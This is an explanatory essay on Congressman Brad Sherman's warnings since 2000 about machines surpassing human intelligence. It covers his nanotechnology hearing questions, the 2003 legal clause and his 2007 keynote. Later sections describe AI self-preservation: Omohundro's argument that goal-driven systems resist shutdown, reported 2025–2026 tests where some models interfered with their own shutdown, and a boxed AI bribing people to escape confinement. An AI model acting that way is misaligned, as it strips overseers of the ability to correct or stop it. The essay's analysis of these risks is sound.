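# Brad Sherman's warnings in the 2000s that machines would surpass human intelligence

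## Sherman and the debate about intelligent machines around 2000

Brad Sherman is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Los Angeles. Since May 2000 he has argued that engineers may create beings more intelligent than humans, and that lawmakers should work on the question long before that happens. He calls the subject "engineered intelligence", a term that covers both computer engineers who build thinking machines and genetic engineers who alter human or animal DNA. Sherman (2007), in *Engineered Intelligence*, a keynote speech to a healthcare technology conference, called it "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". Superhuman AI is now an ordinary subject of legislation and party argument, but when Sherman took it up, mostly inventors, novelists and magazine essayists discussed it, and his own staff advised him to leave it alone. His speeches and one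 clause in a 2003 law on nanotechnology let readers check an early political warning against what followed.

Sherman entered the House in January 1997. His district, now California's 32nd, includes the San Fernando Valley and much of the West Side of Los Angeles (Office of Congressman Brad Sherman, *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later*, 2026). By April 2003 he sat on the House Committee on Science, whose printed hearing record, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), lists its members. Much of his other work concerned the spread of nuclear weapons. By June 2008 he chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' subcommittee on terrorism, nonproliferation and trade, which held the hearing recorded in *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008).

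Sherman's nuclear work gave him his main comparison. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2000) for 6 June, he argued that a missile shield would not stop Iran, Iraq or North Korea from smuggling a bomb into an American city. He later turned to intelligent machines, introducing the subject with Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about the atom.

### Floor, hearing and markup

Sherman pressed his case on the House floor, in committee hearings and in a committee markup, and these settings carry very different weight.

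Sherman gave his early warnings in "special orders", evening blocks of up to an hour in which members can talk about anything they like, usually to a nearly empty chamber. No vote follows, whereas a speech during debate on a bill may change votes. On 17 May 2000 he had expected to speak for five minutes and was given sixty. In *World Bank Should Not Consider Loans to Iran at This Time*, Sherman (2000) apologised in advance for using the extra time on issues he had "not mapped out in detail". The Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings, prints such speeches, and members may revise their remarks. A special order is therefore good evidence of what a member wanted to say on a given date, though not that any colleague listened.

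At a hearing, a committee questions invited witnesses and publishes their testimony. The chairman controls the agenda, so a hearing on an unusual subject means that someone with power in the committee thought it worth the committee's time. A hearing can give members expert statements to quote for years afterwards, even though it doesn't change the law. Sherman used the Science Committee's hearing of April 2003 in this way.

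Sherman's one lasting legislative result began on 1 May 2003 at a markup held by the House Committee on Science. A markup is the meeting at which a committee debates and amends a bill before sending it to the full chamber. Text that survives it may bind federal agencies, even if few people noticed it at the time. The committee's report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), describes members voting on more than a dozen amendments that day. They settled nearly all of them by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. One amendment went to a roll call and passed by 22 to 19.

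### The ideas in circulation

None of the technical ideas was Sherman's own. The oldest came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 article, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, the better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

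The argument contains no date, and it assumes that each generation of machines gains enough ability to manage the next improvement, which may be harder than the last. If the difficulty grows faster than the ability, progress slows and no explosion occurs. Sherman did not use the argument in 2000. It appears in his 2007 speech, where better computers help to build better computers in "a positive feedback loop". He revised the web text of that speech in 2013, but the same sentence is in his prepared statement for the 2008 hearing, so he had the idea by 2008 at the latest. He did not mention Good in either text.

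Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, estimated when computers would match the brain's raw computing power in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines: When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence* (1999). He multiplied about 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gave 20 million billion calculations per second. He then extended the past trend in computing power per dollar and concluded that an ordinary personal computer would reach that figure around 2020.

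The result depends on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by a constant factor in each period. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, it rises about a thousandfold in ten years and about a millionfold in twenty. People who expect the next twenty years to resemble the last twenty will badly underestimate the change. Reason magazine reported that Kurzweil, in a keynote to some 400 nanotechnologists in a Washington suburb, said the rate of progress itself was doubling every decade.

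But a computer as fast as a brain still needs software that does what a brain does. Kurzweil expected scientists to get that software by working out the brain's own design. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that they would do this in the 2020s. This was the weaker half of the forecast, because progress in understanding the brain is much harder to extrapolate from a trend than the price of computation.

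Bill Joy accepted much of this timetable and found it alarming. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, and had helped to write the Unix operating system. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". The Science Committee's staff later quoted those words in their briefing for the 2003 hearing. The column *Manifest Technology* quotes Joy's expectation that by 2030 engineers would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. This matches Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. If the number doubles every eighteen months, it grows about a millionfold in thirty years.

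Joy considered these technologies more dangerous than nuclear ones because more people could use them. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, conspicuous plants, but he argued that the new technologies would require little beyond knowledge, so small groups or individuals could cause disasters that previously only states could cause. He also feared that self-replicating devices could keep spreading, unlike a bomb, which explodes once. He wanted researchers to give up some lines of work altogether. "I won't work on nanotechnology," he said in a talk that Jackson (2000) covered for a government computing newspaper in *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages*. Many experts dismissed the essay as science fiction, as the committee's briefing noted. Even so, Joy gave that talk at the headquarters of the National Science Foundation, with the Pentagon's research agency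 as a co-sponsor, so parts of the federal government were at least willing to listen to him.

### Why the subject came up as nanotechnology

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, a joint research effort of ten federal agencies, began with a budget request of $464 million for the fiscal year 2001. The request for 2004 was $849 million, 83 per cent more. Congress does not always provide what presidents request, but these sums explain why the Science Committee wanted a statute to organise the work. The House bill of 2003 defined nanotechnology as science and engineering aimed at creating materials, devices and systems "at the atomic and ...". Members worried about where the technology might lead now had a bill they could amend.

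Congressional interest in nanotechnology was still fairly new. In 2003, one of the senators behind a companion bill told the Senate Commerce Committee that many colleagues had recently thought it "too small of an issue" to focus on.

The word "nanotechnology" was also broad enough to cover Sherman's concerns. Joy had grouped nanotechnology with genetics and robotics, and computer chips were shrinking towards the scale of molecules. Sherman expected genetic engineering and computer engineering to meet in nanotechnology. He told the House in May 2000 that somebody building at the molecular level might combine silicon chips with brain cells, and that it would then be hard to decide whether the product was biological or mechanical. He later adopted the terms "wet nanotechnology" for genetic engineering and "dry nanotechnology" for computer engineering.

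The label's drawback was that it grouped the question of superhuman minds with much more immediate ones, such as whether tiny particles are toxic in living tissue, which had a better claim on research money. Even those had received little study. In a 2002 review of the programme, the National Academy of Sciences found that the National Science Foundation had invited proposals on the social effects of nanotechnology for 2001, received few and funded none. The Academy blamed the design of the competition, which made social scientists compete with physicists and engineers before panels that included no social scientists. Anyone who wanted Congress to fund societal implications research, meaning study of a technology's ethical, legal, environmental and social effects, could cite the review as evidence that such research was lacking.

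### The first warning

The earliest warning by Sherman found so far is a speech of 17 May 2000 (Congressional Record, 2000), which the 2008 hearing record reprints as an appendix. Its wording suggests that there was no earlier one. Sherman called the issue "really without a name" and said it had him stumped. He also said his staff had warned him that he would be the only person talking about it and would "look weird". Consistent with this date, he told the House in April 2023 that he had first addressed engineered intelligence 23 years earlier (Sherman, 2023, *Issues of the Day*). A June 2026 press release from his office wrongly says that he first raised artificial intelligence in a university commencement address in 2005.

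Sherman raised engineered intelligence in the last minutes of his hour, after discussing a World Bank loan to Iran and trade with China. He ranked it with nuclear proliferation, environmental catastrophe and overpopulation as a threat to humankind's "continued prosperous existence". Genetic engineers, he said, might produce an animal far cleverer than a sheepdog but less self-aware than a person, and he asked whether it would be a better guide dog or a slave race. They might also, within "20 years or 30 years or 50 years", create an intelligence beyond that of any human who had ever lived. Computer engineers might do the same with silicon, and their machines "may or may not regard us as their appropriate peers or masters". He gave no date for the machines and did not know which group would succeed first. He said a friend had suggested that the last human decision might be whether our successors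 are carbon-based or silicon-based, a line he has repeated ever since.

Much of this concerned what people would owe to the beings they made, including whether the Constitution should protect them. Sherman described no route by which a machine would seize power. He complained that science had moved faster than ethics with the atomic bomb, and he expected it to happen again. He placed Einstein's letter to Roosevelt "a few years before World War II", but it dates from August 1939, the month before war began in Europe. The error slightly weakens his comparison, since a wartime government had little chance of holding a long public debate about a secret weapon.

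Sherman had probably learned of the wider debate second-hand. Joy had spoken at the National Science Foundation twelve days before, and Sherman's list of biological engineering, silicon engineering and nanotechnology is close to Joy's. But he did not name Joy in these remarks, and he thought nobody had addressed the topic. He did mention a book about thinking machines capable of spirituality. When he returned to the subject on 6 June, he gave its title as *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and admitted he had not read it.

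The June speech was somewhat more specific about timing. He said the possibilities he described would not arrive in that decade, and perhaps not in the next, but would "certainly" come within the lifetime of the younger people in the room. He now said that engineered intelligence could pose more severe ethical issues than nuclear weapons did. (The official text has "remembered intelligence" here, almost certainly a transcription error, because the usual phrase appears a few paragraphs later.) He wished scientists had given political leaders 20 or 30 years' notice of the bomb, so that the leaders could have agreed on rules before it existed.

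Sherman asked only for a national commission on engineered intelligence. In May he had planned a bill to create one. By June he expected to propose it "probably next Congress", which would convene in January 2001, unless colleagues wanted to start sooner. The commission would advise future lawmakers on minds of silicon or carbon that approached or exceeded the human level. Sherman did not claim to have the answers himself, and he told the House that it was a tradition in Washington to create a commission when one does not know what to do.

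## 2003: The nanotechnology hearing and the clause in federal law

By the spring of 2003 Sherman had a bill he could attach his question to. In February, Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who chaired the House Committee on Science, and Mike Honda, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, had introduced H.R. 766, which would put the government's nanotechnology programme into law. The bill already required research on "societal and ethical concerns" but did not mention intelligence of any kind until Sherman got it amended less than three months later.

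### The question to the witnesses

On 9 April the House Committee on Science heard four witnesses on those concerns. Kurzweil was the only one known for work on artificial intelligence. Vicki Colvin, a chemist, ran a centre at Rice University that studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment. Langdon Winner was a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Christine Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, which had drafted guidelines for the responsible development of molecular nanotechnology, which means building products molecule by molecule.

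Sherman spoke straight after Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican who chaired the subcommittee on space. Rohrabacher objected to letting "sociology and literature majors" define the goals of engineers, and he warned that public panels would give a forum to "nuts". Sherman replied that poets had made people want to go into space long before Rohrabacher's subcommittee funded space travel. He added that the defence secretary was briefing members on the Iraq war that morning, and he called the war a "technology control project" meant to keep the wrong people from doing the wrong kinds of science. The comparison was clever, but disarming a hostile government has little in common with steering research at home.

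He then told the witnesses that intelligence was "the most explosive thing in the universe". He said that people who would choose nuclear fusion, by which he plainly meant the bomb, forget that intelligence gave us fusion. His argument was that intelligence produces other powerful things, so increasing it matters more than any single invention. Sherman expected that if a disease like SARS emerged 20 years later, scientists would find a cure in weeks instead of years, but that the problems intelligence causes, such as nuclear weapons, would probably grow as well. He gave no reason to think that either the benefits or the problems would grow faster.

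Sherman went back about 100,000 years for a precedent, to the meeting of Cro-Magnon humans and Neanderthals, which he called the last increase in intelligence. In the transcript, he wonders whether the next intelligence will be "our prodigy or our competitor", though he probably said "progeny". The comparison is shaky because researchers still disagree about whether Neanderthals were less intelligent than the people who replaced them.

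After his five minutes ran out, Sherman asked each witness how many years any branch of nanotechnology would need to produce "an intelligence that surpasses any known human intelligence". He told them to shout out a number large enough that nobody would hold them to it, since the committee would forget the answer in less than a decade.

Kurzweil said 26 years, or 2029. Colvin said 45 years, or 2048. Winner said, "Actually, I hope never." Peterson, who answered last, said 25 to 30 years, or 2028 to 2033.

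These numbers are weak evidence of what experts believed in 2003. The witnesses had seconds to think, and Sherman did not say whether a machine had to surpass people at everything or only at some things. His question also covered genetic engineering, so a witness could have had a genetically altered human in mind. Winner expressed a wish, not a forecast. Of the three who made forecasts, Kurzweil and Peterson had built careers on predicting rapid change, and Colvin was a chemist with no particular expertise in computing. Still, all three gave dates within the lifetimes of people then alive, and Sherman now had those dates in a printed congressional record.

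Winner objected to the goal of this kind of research, which he said was "plowing onward to create a successor species to the human being". He said the public would be profoundly distressed to learn of it, and asked why public money should go towards an eventual race of post-humans. Kurzweil answered that people with Parkinson's disease or hearing loss already had computers in their brains, and that such technology would end up enhancing the human species. He defined humans as the species that seeks to extend its own horizons.

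That definition settles the dispute by changing what "human" means. Almost any ambitious descendant would count as human, whatever it was made of and however it treated everyone else. The definition also leaves out machines that never merge with people, which Kurzweil conceded later in the hearing would be developed too. Sherman noticed this problem. In a second round of questions, he said that Winner seemed to want to count the fingers and toes, and he asked Kurzweil whether, as a Neanderthal, he would have been happy to meet a Cro-Magnon. Winner said it mattered more who got to do the counting, since most of the world's six billion people had no part in these projects and might want a say.

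Peterson was surprised that a congressman had raised the subject. She said people often called her own work science fiction, and she replied that a picture of the world 30 years ahead may be wrong if it sounds like science fiction, but "if it doesn't sound like science fiction, you are definitely wrong". Sherman has repeated the line ever since. It is a good argument against dismissing a forecast merely because it sounds strange, but it doesn't help in choosing among strange forecasts, most of which turn out to be false.

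Colvin soon qualified the number she had given. Chris Bell, a Houston Democrat, asked her whether nanotechnology researchers aimed at a "post-species". She replied that she could not predict the future, that many proposals for self-replicating devices were untenable, and that she agreed with Kurzweil that greater intelligence would become part of who we are. But she said such possibilities were so far off, and could go so many ways, that nobody could study them with much accuracy. She wanted the committee to look first at effects on health. Later she said that materials behave differently at each scale, so engineers cannot rely on trend lines and assume that devices will keep getting smaller.

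Her objection bears directly on the research programme Sherman wanted, which would have needed something specific to study. Kurzweil answered that scientists looked only one or two generations of technology ahead. A generation of technology had once lasted as long as a human one, he said, but now took two to four years, so five or six would pass quickly. If he was right, waiting for more clarity would leave little time to act. The two arguments are compatible, and a committee could reasonably have funded both toxicology and a small amount of long-range study.

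### What the committee accepted and refused

Sherman brought four amendments to the markup on 1 May, two of them jointly with Bell. The House Committee on Science adopted three by voice vote:

- The programme's research on societal concerns would cover environmental concerns and the possible development of nonhuman intelligence.
- The National Academy of Sciences would study, within six years, whether the country needed standards or guidelines for "safe nanotechnology". The subjects included self-replicating machines, "human brain extenders" and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence.
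- The programme's annual report to Congress would show how much each agency spent on societal and ethical research. Bell was co-sponsor of this one.

None of them seems to have been controversial. The only amendment that divided the committee in a roll-call vote was Boehlert's own, which made technical changes, raised the sums for the Department of Energy and let the administration use an existing advisory committee. In its report on the bill, the committee explained that the research should address technologies that might create "entities with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today". Roughly half of living people already meet that standard, but the explanation shows that the committee understood what Sherman was asking about. Explanations in committee reports guide agencies but do not bind them as the text of a law does.

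The fourth amendment, also with Bell, would have reserved at least 5 per cent of the programme's appropriations for research on societal and ethical implications. The committee rejected it by voice vote. The bill authorised $713 million for 2004, $784.5 million for 2005 and $864 million for 2006, or $2,361.5 million in all. If Congress had later appropriated the full amount, the reserved share would have been about $118 million over three years.

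The committee's report records the result but not the debate, though witnesses and members argued much the same point at the hearing and on the House floor. Kurzweil had recommended spending 3 to 5 per cent, the share the Human Genome Project had spent on its programme on ethical, legal and social implications. Colvin thought a dedicated allocation was the most important thing the committee could provide. She said most scientists would rather cure cancer than find out that some nanomaterial might cause it, so this work would lose out unless somebody protected it. The National Science Foundation had funded no such proposals for 2001, which supported her argument.

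On the other side, Sheila Jackson-Lee, a Texas Democrat who favoured more of this research, described colleagues as reluctant to "micromanage the administration by assigning dollar values". Boehlert wanted every nanotechnology centre to consider ethical questions as part of its ordinary work. He drew the opposite lesson from the genome project, where he said separate ethics research had shown how easily such work becomes irrelevant to the science. His argument is stronger against a separate institute than against a reserved share, because agencies could have spent the 5 per cent inside the laboratories. But a fixed share risked funding poor work, because the foundation had received few proposals for 2001 and agencies would have had to spend some $36 million in the first year.

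Winner had described a problem for both camps. He had seen ethicists become so friendly with the researchers they studied that they raised only trivial issues. Funding would not solve this, and placing ethicists in the laboratories might make it worse.

The defeat mattered more for Sherman's subject than for most others. Regulators and manufacturers, among others, clearly needed toxicology research to know whether products were safe. Nobody needed an answer about superhuman intelligence by the next budget year, so without reserved money, research on it had to compete with work that looked more urgent.

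### The House debate

The House Committee on Science's bill reached the floor on 7 May. Sherman was given five minutes and offered to "drag out" his speech until Boehlert's next speakers arrived. He predicted that nanotechnology would probably solve most of the problems the House argued about, such as energy and health care, and would create harder ones. His only example was new levels of intelligence, produced by genetic or computer engineering. He said these might be humanity's protector or competitor, might regard people as pets, and might change the definition of a human being.

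He told the House that these issues would not arrive that decade, but that people would need more than a decade to work out how to deal with them. This point about lead time is the most useful part of the speech, but it does not by itself show that the work had to begin in 2003. If 2028, the earliest date given in April, was right, a decade of preparation could have begun in about 2018. Starting sooner made sense if the forecast dates might be too late, or if Congress would take many years to begin.

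Three years earlier Sherman had told the House that nobody seemed to be addressing the issue, and by 2003 he had been looking for people who studied it. He said he had just spent two days at a Foresight Institute conference in Palo Alto and had long discussions there with Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous. Sherman credited Drexler with coining the word, although the Japanese scientist Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974. He also met people from the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with artificial intelligence that is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

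His examples that afternoon were mostly about fairness and status. He supported a proposal for panels of ordinary citizens. He recalled that he could not take a calculator into his accountancy examination, and asked what examiners would do about candidates with chips in their brains. He expected such chips within a decade, but no such aid for accountants existed in 2013. He also asked whether a basketball league should admit players whose parents had chosen their genes for height, and what people would do "when a computer first asks us for the minimum wage". "Before we change what it is to be human," he said, "we ought to ask humans what they think". The House accepted a milder version of the proposal, which let the programme's managers decide how to consult the public.

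Sherman also overstated the study he had won at the markup. The bill listed seven subjects for a study of whether safety standards were necessary, but it set no standards itself. Sherman said it identified six safety standards, and that following even some of them would be enough to "put 'Prey' to rest", a reference to Michael Crichton's novel about swarms of tiny self-replicating robots.

Members disagreed mainly about other matters. Bell wanted the bill to name toxicological studies. Boehlert replied that this "overspecifies" the research and that the administration opposed it. The House rejected Bell's amendment by 214 to 209. It also rejected an amendment on clean energy, by 217 to 207. During the debate on Bell's amendment, Ralph Hall of Texas, the committee's senior Democrat, read out the words about "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" to show where Bell's addition would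 fit, and nobody objected to them.

The House then passed the bill by 405 votes to 19. The margin is very weak evidence of members' views on thinking machines. Many speakers cited a forecast that nanotechnology would be a trillion-dollar market by 2015, and many praised laboratories in their own districts. Sherman's clause was part of a popular spending bill, and members who had never thought about the clause had no reason to vote against the bill.

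### From "nonhuman" to "exceeds human capacity"

The House passed the final text by voice vote on 20 November, this time as a Senate bill, S. 189. The Congressional Record's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) prints the text in full, along with the short, friendly debate. Sherman did not speak, but Hall complimented him and Bell for championing the provisions on the technology's potential problems. President George W. Bush signed the bill on 3 December as Public Law 108-153.

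Sherman's subject survived in different words.

| | House committee's text, May 2003 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| New minds | "nonhuman intelligence" | "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" |
| Changes to people | "human performance enhancement" | "enhancing human intelligence" |
| Duty | concerns "will be addressed" | concerns "are considered" |
| Academy study | "safe nanotechnology", within six years | "responsible development", by 10 June 2005 |

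The new wording is narrower and more exact. "Nonhuman intelligence" would have covered a computer of modest ability or a genetically engineered animal of the kind Sherman described in 2000. The enacted clause covers machines only if they exceed human capacity, and biology only if somebody uses nanotechnology to raise human intelligence. Unlike the earlier wording, it states plainly in federal law that machines might surpass people.

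It is unclear who made the change. Boehlert told the House that the text reflected two months of negotiation with the Senate, but no speaker that day attributed the clause to a particular negotiator. The House committee had already used the idea of surpassing humans in May, before those talks, to explain "nonhuman intelligence." The negotiators may have moved that explanation into the text, with a threshold higher than the average person.

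The clause imposes a modest duty. The national nanotechnology programme must ensure that people consider these concerns while the technology develops, through a research programme, activities at the nanotechnology centres, the integration of ethical research with technical research, and regular public discussion. The clause does not ban any experiments or give any regulator power over artificial intelligence. Superhuman intelligence is one example in a list that also includes legal and environmental concerns, so an agency could spend its whole budget for societal concerns on studying toxic particles and still argue that it was doing what Congress had asked.

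The law also kept the spending report that Sherman and Bell had secured, but the report would not have revealed such a choice, because the law requires only one budget figure for all the activities under that paragraph, with no separate figure for intelligence. The law did not restore the 5 per cent reserve. The Congressional Record shows authorisations of about $3.7 billion over the four fiscal years 2005 to 2008. Five per cent of that would have been about $184 million.

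The clause was also limited by its subject, the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. The law defines nanotechnology as work at the atomic and molecular scale that aims at "fundamentally new molecular organization, properties, and functions". Better software running on ordinary chips would fit that definition poorly, even if it surpassed every human. Sherman had got the clause into law by treating computer engineering as a branch of nanotechnology, so the duty it created depended more on how engineers built the machine than on what it could do.

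The Academy's study had a somewhat wider scope. Its National Research Council was to assess, once, whether the country needed standards, guidelines or strategies for six subjects. The last was the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence, whether or not that intelligence exceeded the human level. The Council was to report its findings to Congress in the first of a series of reviews due every three years. It could recommend rules, but only Congress or an agency with the necessary powers could impose them. The law authorised funding only through fiscal year 2008, but its clause on artificial intelligence has no expiry date.

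## 2004 to 2010: Speeches, supercomputers and the comparison with nuclear weapons

The 2003 law directed federal agencies to consider machines that might surpass people, but did not require anyone to make such machines safe. Over the next few years, Sherman began to ask for that. He wanted researchers to build very capable computers with no interest in their own survival, and he explained why in a keynote speech in December 2007.

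### A request for machines without ambition

In a 2005 commencement address at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sherman told graduates that computer engineers were "roughly three decades away from creating a self-aware computer" far more intelligent than people, even people with UCLA degrees. The wording comes from the university's 2026 ceremony, where he quoted the line in remarks published by his congressional office. His forecast pointed to around 2035, a little later than the dates Kurzweil and Peterson had given the Science Committee. It also added self-awareness. In 2003 he had asked the witnesses only about intelligence, and a machine might have one without the other.

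The following year, Sherman made a more practical request at a House Science Committee meeting. The committee met on 7 June 2006 to consider two bills on research and science teaching, H.R. 5356 and H.R. 5358, according to the committee Democrats' *Democrats Significantly Improve and Support House Competitiveness Legislation* (2006). One bill, the Early Career Research Act, offered grants to young academics for high-risk research and helped universities buy shared equipment such as supercomputers. Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities, reported that Sherman proposed no amendment but asked for further discussion and perhaps a report. Citing expert opinion, he said somebody would build a supercomputer that "exceeds human intelligence" in about 25 years. He hoped some of the researchers the bills supported would work on ensuring that such machines "avoid self-awareness … and ambition".

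Boehlert, still the chairman, replied, "My grandson has a Gameboy that exceeds my intelligence." The committee approved the bill unanimously. *Brad Sherman*, a post on the political humour site Wonkette, made fun of the request.

Sherman offered no text, so the bill gave agencies no new duty on the subject. But his 2006 request was more useful to a scientist than the clause he had won in 2003, because he named a property that engineers should try to leave out rather than a broad concern for agencies to consider.

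In the keynote, Sherman said he had also taken this request to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, urging it to design computers for the greatest possible usefulness "while avoiding self-awareness, or at least ambition". He gave no date or occasion for these appeals, so the evidence for them is his own account. They must have come before June 2008, because his sentence describing them was already in print by then.

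DARPA had different interests at the time. Its director, Anthony Tether, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 12 May 2005 that the agency had shifted its computer science towards "cognitive" computing, in which a machine learns its user's habits. He cited Bill Gates's remark that a computer that learns would be worth more than ten Microsofts. A year earlier, DARPA had held a two-day workshop in Washington on self-aware computers. *Report on the 2004 DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems* (Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, 2007) described the field as basic research at an early stage. Participants discussed what self-awareness means, what a self-aware system could do that others could not, and which practical uses might come first.

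So Sherman was asking the agency to avoid something its researchers thought might be valuable but could not yet define. Engineers will struggle to leave out a property if nobody can tell when it is present. His fallback, "or at least ambition", was the better research goal because ambition in his sense is easier to test for. Researchers can observe whether a machine tries to stop people from switching it off.

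### The text of the keynote

Sherman gave the keynote at the World Healthcare Innovation and Technology Conference on 10 December 2007. The version on his website dates from October 2013, but the House Committee on Foreign Affairs printed all but the first page of the speech in the record of his 2008 hearing. Most of the argument is the same in both versions.

The 2013 text dropped some of the dates in the 2008 printing, which made Sherman's forecasts about biology harder to check. In 2008 he predicted that bio-engineers would be able to create a 2,000-pound mammal with a 300-pound brain in "roughly 30 or 40 years". The 2013 text repeats the prediction without the date. In 2008 he also thought it possible that within 30 or 40 years "our children" would resemble us less than a butterfly resembles a caterpillar. By 2013 he had changed "our children" to "our grandchildren" and removed the number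 of years.

The 2008 record leaves out the part of the speech that contains two passages discussed below, one on the "consensus" of experts and one on the computer in a box, so their wording may date from after 2007.

The first of them is the weakest claim in the speech. Sherman told the healthcare conference that the consensus of the experts who testified in 2003 was that in roughly 25 years a computer would exceed human intelligence and pass the Turing test, in which a person exchanging text messages cannot tell the computer from a human. There was no such consensus. Only two of the four witnesses, Kurzweil and Peterson, had given figures close to 25 years, and their figures were not strictly forecasts about computers, since the question had also covered genetic engineering.

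Sherman had already cited expert opinion for a similar figure at the 2006 markup, so the claim was not a one-time slip. "About 25 years" pointed to 2031 when counted from the markup, and 25 years from the hearing ends in 2028.

### From the computer in a box to the washing machine

Sherman began with two routes to engineered intelligence, computers and DNA. He expected intelligent computers to help people build more intelligent ones, which is roughly Good's argument of 1965. He did not know whether the result would be like HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, or Data, the earnest android in *Star Trek*, "or perhaps both".

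Sherman then addressed the objection that even a malevolent computer is harmless because it sits in a box and cannot affect the world. He answered that there are people who would "sell hands to the Beelzebub, in return for a good stock tip". A computer that can predict share prices could trade its predictions for physical work by someone who wants the money. This is a good reply, because keeping such a machine confined would require everyone with access to it to refuse every offer, and a cleverer machine would make better offers. Developers have since weakened the objection further by connecting their most capable systems to the internet.

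Sherman took comfort from the idea that a machine would not bribe anyone unless it wanted something. A computer might be intelligent, or even self-aware, without being ambitious. By ambition he meant a survival instinct together with a desire to affect the world so as to survive, and usually to multiply. A very intelligent computer might be like his washing machine, which, he said, did not seem to care whether he turned it off, unlike his pet mouse.

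Neither example shows great intelligence without ambition, which is the case he needed. The mouse shows that a creature can have ambition without much intelligence. The washing machine has no desire to stay on, but it also can't understand that someone might switch it off.

Biology worried him more on this point. He argued that DNA is "inherently ambitious" because microbes that did not seek to survive or replicate failed to do so. Anything engineers build from DNA starts with billions of years of selection for survival behind it. This is a sound account of where the drive comes from, but it doesn't show that engineers could never weaken it. Sherman himself had told the House in 2000 that people had bred dogs to be docile and obedient. Software could also come under a similar selection pressure if companies keep and copy the programs that are most persistent in reaching their goals.

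The biological route also looked slower. A Congressional Research Service memo in the 2008 hearing record reported that no technique then in use could deliver a gene to every cell in the body. It said scientists were years, "and probably decades", from fully understanding the genetics of complex traits. Forecasting a 300-pound brain was therefore much more speculative than forecasting faster computers, which were already improving every year.

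Sherman returned to the Neanderthals, this time dating their meeting with our ancestors to 50,000 years ago instead of 100,000. "It did not work out so well for the Neanderthals," he said. By his own reasoning, the comparison best fits the biological route, because the Neanderthals and our ancestors both wanted to survive and lived off the same land. A computer that wanted nothing would have no reason to compete with anyone, though its owner might have one.

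He had also once seen a race between genetic engineers and computer engineers, but he now thought the most likely outcome was a combination of technologies, such as people with altered DNA, implanted chips, drugs that raise intelligence, or all of these. Doctors would use the techniques first to cure disease and then to enhance healthy people. If so, a successor species might arrive gradually, with no obvious moment for a legislature to act.

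Sherman proposed planning ahead so that people could have the benefits of supercomputers and bio-engineering "without creating new levels of intelligence". They could then pause and decide whether they wanted to create "a new intelligent species or two". This proposal, made at the end of the keynote, was stricter than what he had asked of DARPA. The DARPA standard allowed a machine far more intelligent than any human, provided that it had no ambition. Under the keynote proposal, nobody would build that machine until people had made a decision. Sherman did not say who would decide, or how anyone would make a competitor wait.

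Sherman allowed that the answer might be yes. He quoted Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wondered in 1913 whether man might be like a grub preparing a chamber for a winged thing it has never seen. Sherman said he didn't know "whether to cry or rejoice".

### Whether a useful machine can be indifferent

A few months after the keynote, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro published the paper "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), which directly challenges the washing machine argument. Omohundro considered systems that have a goal and choose their actions by predicting how well each will serve it. Such a system can do nothing more for its goal once it is switched off, so staying on serves almost any goal better. A system clever enough to recognize this will tend to protect itself, even if nobody built in a survival instinct. It will also tend to gather resources and make copies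 of itself, since these help with most goals too.

Omohundro's example was a robot built to play chess. Suppose its only goal is to win a tournament, and it has a 60 per cent chance of winning if people can switch it off and a 90 per cent chance if they can't. If disabling the switch has no downside, the robot will disable it, even though it has no fear of death.

This is a serious problem for Sherman's request to DARPA. He hoped for machines that were as useful as possible but had no ambition, yet much of a machine's usefulness comes from pursuing a goal over many steps and working around obstacles, which can include an off switch. The washing machine avoids this problem only because it runs through a fixed cycle and never compares possible futures.

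Omohundro was describing what happens unless designers take steps to prevent it, so his argument does not prove that every intelligent machine will resist. Designers might build a system that values accepting correction, or one that answers questions and has no lasting goal. A system might also fail to foresee the switch, or give the future so little weight that resisting isn't worthwhile. Sherman was right that intelligence does not logically require ambition, but he was too optimistic if he thought intelligent machines would normally lack it.

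In tests in 2025 and 2026, some leading AI models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown so that they could finish a task, while others usually complied. The models that interfered behaved more like the systems Omohundro described than like the washing machine. The differences between models suggest that design and training matter, which is what Sherman was counting on.

### Six years or several decades

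The keynote's comparison with nuclear weapons was mostly about time. The United States used a nuclear weapon six years after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Sherman said people would have far more than six years to think about engineered intelligence, "unless we choose to squander the next few decades". He also expected computers and DNA research to arrive gradually and bring their benefits long before their dangers, whereas nuclear technology had brought destruction before power stations and medical uses.

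Sherman pointed out a drawback of that order at his 2008 hearing. As treatments for disease improved, he said, people might push the moral questions aside. With the bomb, governments also had an unmistakable event to respond to, and the main treaty against its spread still took another two and a half decades. Sherman thought any international controls on the new technologies would probably have to come before the technologies themselves.

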